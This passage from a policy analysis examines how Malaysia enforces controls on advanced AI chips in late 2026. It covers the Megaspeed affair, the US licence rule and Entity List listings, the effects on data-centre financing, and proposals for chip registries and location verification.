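The amount of hardware at stake is far greater than what customs has seized. Malaysia's data centres have a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, Teoh reported, and people in the industry estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market. One per cent of the total would power about 1,400 servers at 10 kilowatts each, roughly what a machine with eight high-end Nvidia chips draws. That is almost 14 times the number of servers in the June and October seizures combined. The industry estimate suggests that many operators have customers who would be interested in having the chips in China,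 but it is not evidence of smuggling, because operators can serve those customers without moving any chips out of Malaysia.

Nvidia collects some of the information the government lacks. According to Teoh, it requires its cloud partners to supply some customer details and to cap Chinese business at 49 per cent of their services. But these are private contracts, and MITI has no automatic right to see the records. Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026) reported that on 30 November Johari called on Nvidia to be more open about its buyers so that Malaysia could enforce its rules. He also warned local operators to avoid Megaspeed and its six listed affiliates, and said "backdoor" deals were unacceptable.

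The next day he raised the complaint in parliament. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026). He had proposed that the United States identify the companies and data-centre operators importing Nvidia processors and other advanced AI chips. Malaysia would enter them in its own registry and monitor whether the equipment went elsewhere. The News International reported that he asked how else Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the restrictions.

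Twenty months after his predecessor said publicly that Washington wanted every incoming Nvidia shipment monitored, the ministry that runs the permit rule admitted that it still could not name the importers.

Johari's argument is sound but incomplete. An officer who doesn't know that a company owns 500 controlled servers has no reason to ask where they are. Foreign governments and manufacturers may have records that Malaysia lacks. Singapore has made a similar complaint. According to Teoh, its authorities said on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from US counterparts in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other firms.

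But Malaysia could collect much of the information itself. It has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which Johari said about 55 were operating. MITI could ask the operators which of their tenants keep controlled chips in the data centres, and parliament could require them to answer. A duty to notify MITI of imports would also cover trading companies that keep servers in a warehouse. Ordinary customs declarations are a poor substitute, since a server full of AI chips can fall into the same tariff category as a much less powerful one.

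The government may have held back for fear of slowing investment. Data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion of approved investment in the first half of 2026, or 43.9 per cent of the total, compared with RM1.25 billion in all of 2021. The Megaspeed affair showed that lax records could also be costly. YTL Power, whose group is one of Nvidia's cloud partners in Malaysia, lost about an eighth of its market value in the week the story broke, as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled while lenders waited for Washington to clarify its rules. One of them said that no lender would deal with a company under US investigation. The risk of losing financing may give data-centre operators a stronger reason to check their tenants than anything in the STA.

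An American list would help most with companies such as Speedmatrix, which import chips openly and then keep them for months or years. Even for these companies, the list would go out of date whenever an importer resold its servers inside Malaysia, unless the registry also recorded domestic sales. The list would probably not have stopped the June and October shipments, because the people behind them were only passing through the airport and had disguised the goods, so someone in Malaysia would still have had to open the crates.

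It is also unclear whether the US government had a complete list to give. Before November 2026 most sales of these chips to Malaysia did not need a US licence, so sellers would not have filed licence applications naming the buyers. Nvidia and the server makers that use its chips probably know more, though resellers can hide the final customer from them too, as Singapore's prosecutors allege happened to Dell and Super Micro.

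Washington does not seem to have replied publicly to the request by 6 December. That day Anwar said Malaysia was "still negotiating" over the US chip restrictions and was discussing a joint approach with Singapore, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He had asked Johari and the second finance minister to find out from manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them, but did not mention the list of importers.

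## November and December 2026: the US licence requirement and the debate over what permits can stop

On 19 November 2026, the United States began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, unless an American company would use them. This added a check before chips entered the country. Malaysia's own permit rule, then sixteen months old, applied only when chips left the country or passed through it.

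BIS released the text on 16 November as an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment, and set a comment deadline of 19 January 2027. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days earlier over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS disclosed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

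### Who needs a licence

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the fullest account of the licence requirement, which covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement applies to transfers within those countries as well as shipments to them, so a Malaysian trader who resells servers to a Malaysian data centre now needs an American licence.

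Users with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, but the exporter has to report the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Oracle can therefore keep bringing in chips for its own use, while a supplier to a Malaysian-owned operator has to apply for a licence and wait for a decision.

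A separate control applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. If each chip has a TPP of 16,000, like the hypothetical chip in the Directive example, the limit is 750 chips, or about 94 servers with eight chips each. Those servers would draw less than one megawatt, while roughly 700 megawatts in Malaysia reportedly serve the Chinese market, so the threshold probably covers most large deals.

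If a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor orders 1,000 of these chips, its supplier needs a licence whoever the customers are. If the operator plans to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary, the total is 12.8 million and the data-centre control applies as well. Putting 400 in each of two buildings would not avoid this control if the buildings are networked to work as one. An American-owned operator would be exempt from the country requirement but not from the data-centre control.

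Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Stan reported that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. BIS also tightened its checks on plants that make or package advanced chips for certain designers, which could affect Malaysia's packaging industry.

### What the rule implies about Malaysia's permits

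Stan reported that BIS described the five as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The BIS press release is about remote computing and does not mention Malaysia or the permit rule. The Brazilian Report complained in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) that BIS had never explained why it grouped Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs.

Singapore received the same treatment as Malaysia, although Eco-Business' commentary *The US-China AI chip war* describes it as being in "a significantly stronger position" than its neighbours. Having its own export controls evidently did not earn Singapore an exemption, so the listing does not amount to a judgment on Malaysia's permits.

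In August 2025 a former BIS official thought Malaysia's new controls could convince the United States to loosen its chip curbs, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). But the November 2026 rule resembles the draft that Bloomberg described in July 2025. It restricts Malaysia and Thailand, spares American companies and formally repeals the AI diffusion rule. The permit rule may have helped to delay these restrictions, though nobody has produced evidence that it did, and the Megaspeed affair would have made leniency difficult in any case.

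Malaysia still has a reason to enforce its permits. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions, further licence rules or additions to the Entity List, according to Stan. A record of seizures would help show that Malaysia does not tolerate evasion.

### Seven companies on the Entity List

On 23 November BIS filed another rule adding Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. It placed three of them under Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. MITI counts only the first two as Malaysian (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, which probably explains the difference.

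BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced computing goods. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), which quotes the text, notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Liang (2026) reported the next day, in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, that investigations in Singapore and the United States were continuing.

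Suppliers now need a licence to send the seven companies anything that falls under US export rules, including spare parts, and BIS refuses applications by default. The listing does not remove chips the companies already have. On 24 November MITI said it had asked the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), the agency that promotes and approves investment, to tell data-centre operators not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them services.

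This advice could make the chips harder to trace. If operators evict Speedmatrix, the company would need a permit to send its servers abroad, but it could move them to a warehouse in Selangor without telling MITI. The ministry does not appear to have said who would keep track of them.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia said on 13 November that it did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Five days later the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data-centre operators should comply with the new American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The two positions are compatible, because operators that break US law can lose their supply of chips even if Malaysia does not enforce it.

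Johari also wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of data centres that provide services to third parties. He promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported that industry leaders and economists also wanted clearer guidance, along with government support for affected companies. The rule was 132 pages long, and some operators had only 90 days to obtain a licence.

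On 13 November, before the US rule appeared, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said of Chinese business, "Ours is a trading nation; we welcome investments," and added that he wanted companies to follow the rules, according to Teoh. He announced no restriction on Chinese investors, and one would have been expensive. China and Singapore each invested about RM38 billion in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, behind only the United States at about RM60 billion, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026).

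Lenders were more concerned. Bankers told Teoh that about half of data-centre financing deals had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. Samuel Tan, chief executive of Olive Tree Property Consultants, told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" but had not left. He thought projects that relied heavily on Chinese customers, or had no clear way to comply with US rules, could struggle to raise money.

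A Shanghai-based source who had managed a Malaysian project was more pessimistic, saying that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients, because the expected profit could exceed the penalty for not using it. His figure is one person's guess, but the practice he described would make the planned capacity look more certain than it was. Other industry sources told Mustaffa that data centres with established customers and a wider range of services may be less exposed.

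### What each measure adds on each route

Chinese companies can obtain the use of advanced chips through Malaysia in three main ways, and the permit rule affects them very differently.

| Route | Malaysia's permit rule | US licence for Malaysia | US data-centre control | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers send chips through Malaysia under a false description | Gives customs grounds to seize them | Helps if the papers name a Malaysian buyer | Adds almost nothing | Blocks open sales to listed firms, but not to unknown fronts |
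| A company imports chips openly and re-exports them later | Works if someone notices that the chips are leaving | Lets BIS vet the buyer first | Adds little | Cuts off new supply to listed firms |
| A Chinese company rents chips that stay in Malaysia | Does nothing | Lets BIS refuse chips for a suspect operator | Requires a licence above the threshold | Cuts off new supply to listed cloud firms |

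Malaysia's permit rule is most useful against undeclared transit. The US country licence adds less there, because under US rules goods passing through Malaysia count as exports to their final destination, and chips bound for China already needed a licence. The US licence should help in cases like that of ALX Solutions, whose papers allegedly named recipients in Singapore and Malaysia. An officer in Los Angeles can now stop such a shipment because it lacks a licence, without proving where it would go next. A smuggler can still use a false label or name a buyer in a country outside the five.

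For chips that enter lawfully and leave later, the US rule could supply the customer records that Johari, according to The News International, said Malaysia lacked. BIS will now receive licence applications that name non-American buyers, and monthly reports on the American ones. Together these should come close to the list of importers he wanted for shipments since 19 November, but they would not cover older stock, such as most of Speedmatrix's. US law also generally keeps licence applications confidential, so Washington would have to decide to share them.

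The best argument for the permit rule as a basis for cooperation is that American officials may know who bought a server, but they cannot open a crate at Kuala Lumpur airport. Malaysian officers can, but they had little reason to before July 2025. Senator Tom Cotton's letter of October 2025 partly supports this view. In it, he praised Malaysia's stronger controls but still asked for American action.

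Others, including the economist Geoffrey Williams and the bank MIDF, saw the rule mainly as a message to Washington. Eco-Business wrote more favourably that Malaysia had "acted quickest" in the region and had signalled that it would rather tighten controls than risk its reputation. Malaysia announced no seizures for eleven months, so there was little evidence against the sceptics. The airport cases show that the rule has a practical effect, but only on the transit route.

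Remote access is a different problem because no chip crosses a border. Until November 2026, US law had a similar gap. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. In May 2026 BIS reminded sellers that companies with headquarters in China needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, Quartz (2026) reported. That guidance did not cover Chinese companies renting access to chips owned by others.

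The November rule affects tenants indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips according to what the supplier knows about their use. BIS still does not treat all cloud computing as an export. Morrison Foerster notes that the control also covers later transfers and changes of use, so an operator cannot simply import chips for Malaysian customers and then switch to Chinese customers.

Whether the Chinese engineers who reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives in March 2025 would be caught today depends on who owns their employer and how many chips they used. A customer could hide its parent behind a company in Singapore. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), BIS expects data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on ownership. MITI can offer little help with these checks as long as Malaysian law lets operators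 withhold their end users' names.

### How the seizures compare with the trade

There seems to be no reliable public estimate of how many chips smugglers move through Malaysia, so the share seized cannot be calculated. The size of the wider trade gives some sense of scale.

The June and October seizures were worth about RM102 million, or roughly US$25 million. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to US$12 billion, and that some of those chips may have gone to China. The seizures equal about 0.2 per cent of that sum, so if one per cent of Megaspeed's purchases had been diverted, their value would be nearly five times what customs seized.

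Comparing the number of chips gives a similar impression. At eight chips each, the 102 seized servers would have held 816. The Jakarta Post (2026) cited one unnamed industry source who estimated that suppliers had exported hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese companies outside China in about a year. The estimate is worldwide, has no stated method, and does not measure smuggling. But even against 100,000 chips, the seizures come to less than one per cent. Customs could be catching a good share of the crates that pass through the airport and still see little of how Chinese companies get their computing power.

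### Proposals to track the chips

On 12 November Johari said that Malaysia's own proposed law would require companies applying to build data centres to disclose who would operate the centres, where they would be and how many graphics processors the companies would bring in (Reuters, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). He wanted to make sure that restricted chips were imported for domestic use and stayed in the country.

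A form filed before construction would soon be out of date, because a developer may not know what its tenants will install two years later. Speedmatrix, for example, was a tenant. The law would need to cover the roughly 55 centres already operating, require updates and record serial numbers, since a count alone would not show whether someone had replaced a new server with an old one. Investors may object to the paperwork and to revealing their plans, but that objection is weaker now that many of them must give the US government similar information to get the chips.

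With such a register, inspections would be fairly cheap. If a company has registered 1,000 servers and 50 have been smuggled abroad, an inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The checks would have to be repeated, because a server could be smuggled out after an inspection. The Malaysian government would also find its own officers easier to accept than American ones, though its officers would need training and access to privately owned racks.

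Location verification would allow checks on the chips between visits. A trusted computer in Johor sends a coded challenge that only a particular chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip that close cannot be in China, which is well over 1,500 kilometres from Johor.

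A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can also cause delays. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply at all, so inspectors would still have to visit. Buyers might also distrust hardware that responds to a foreign government, and hackers would have another function to attack. The method also would not help with remote access, since a chip rented to a Chinese company would in fact be in Johor.
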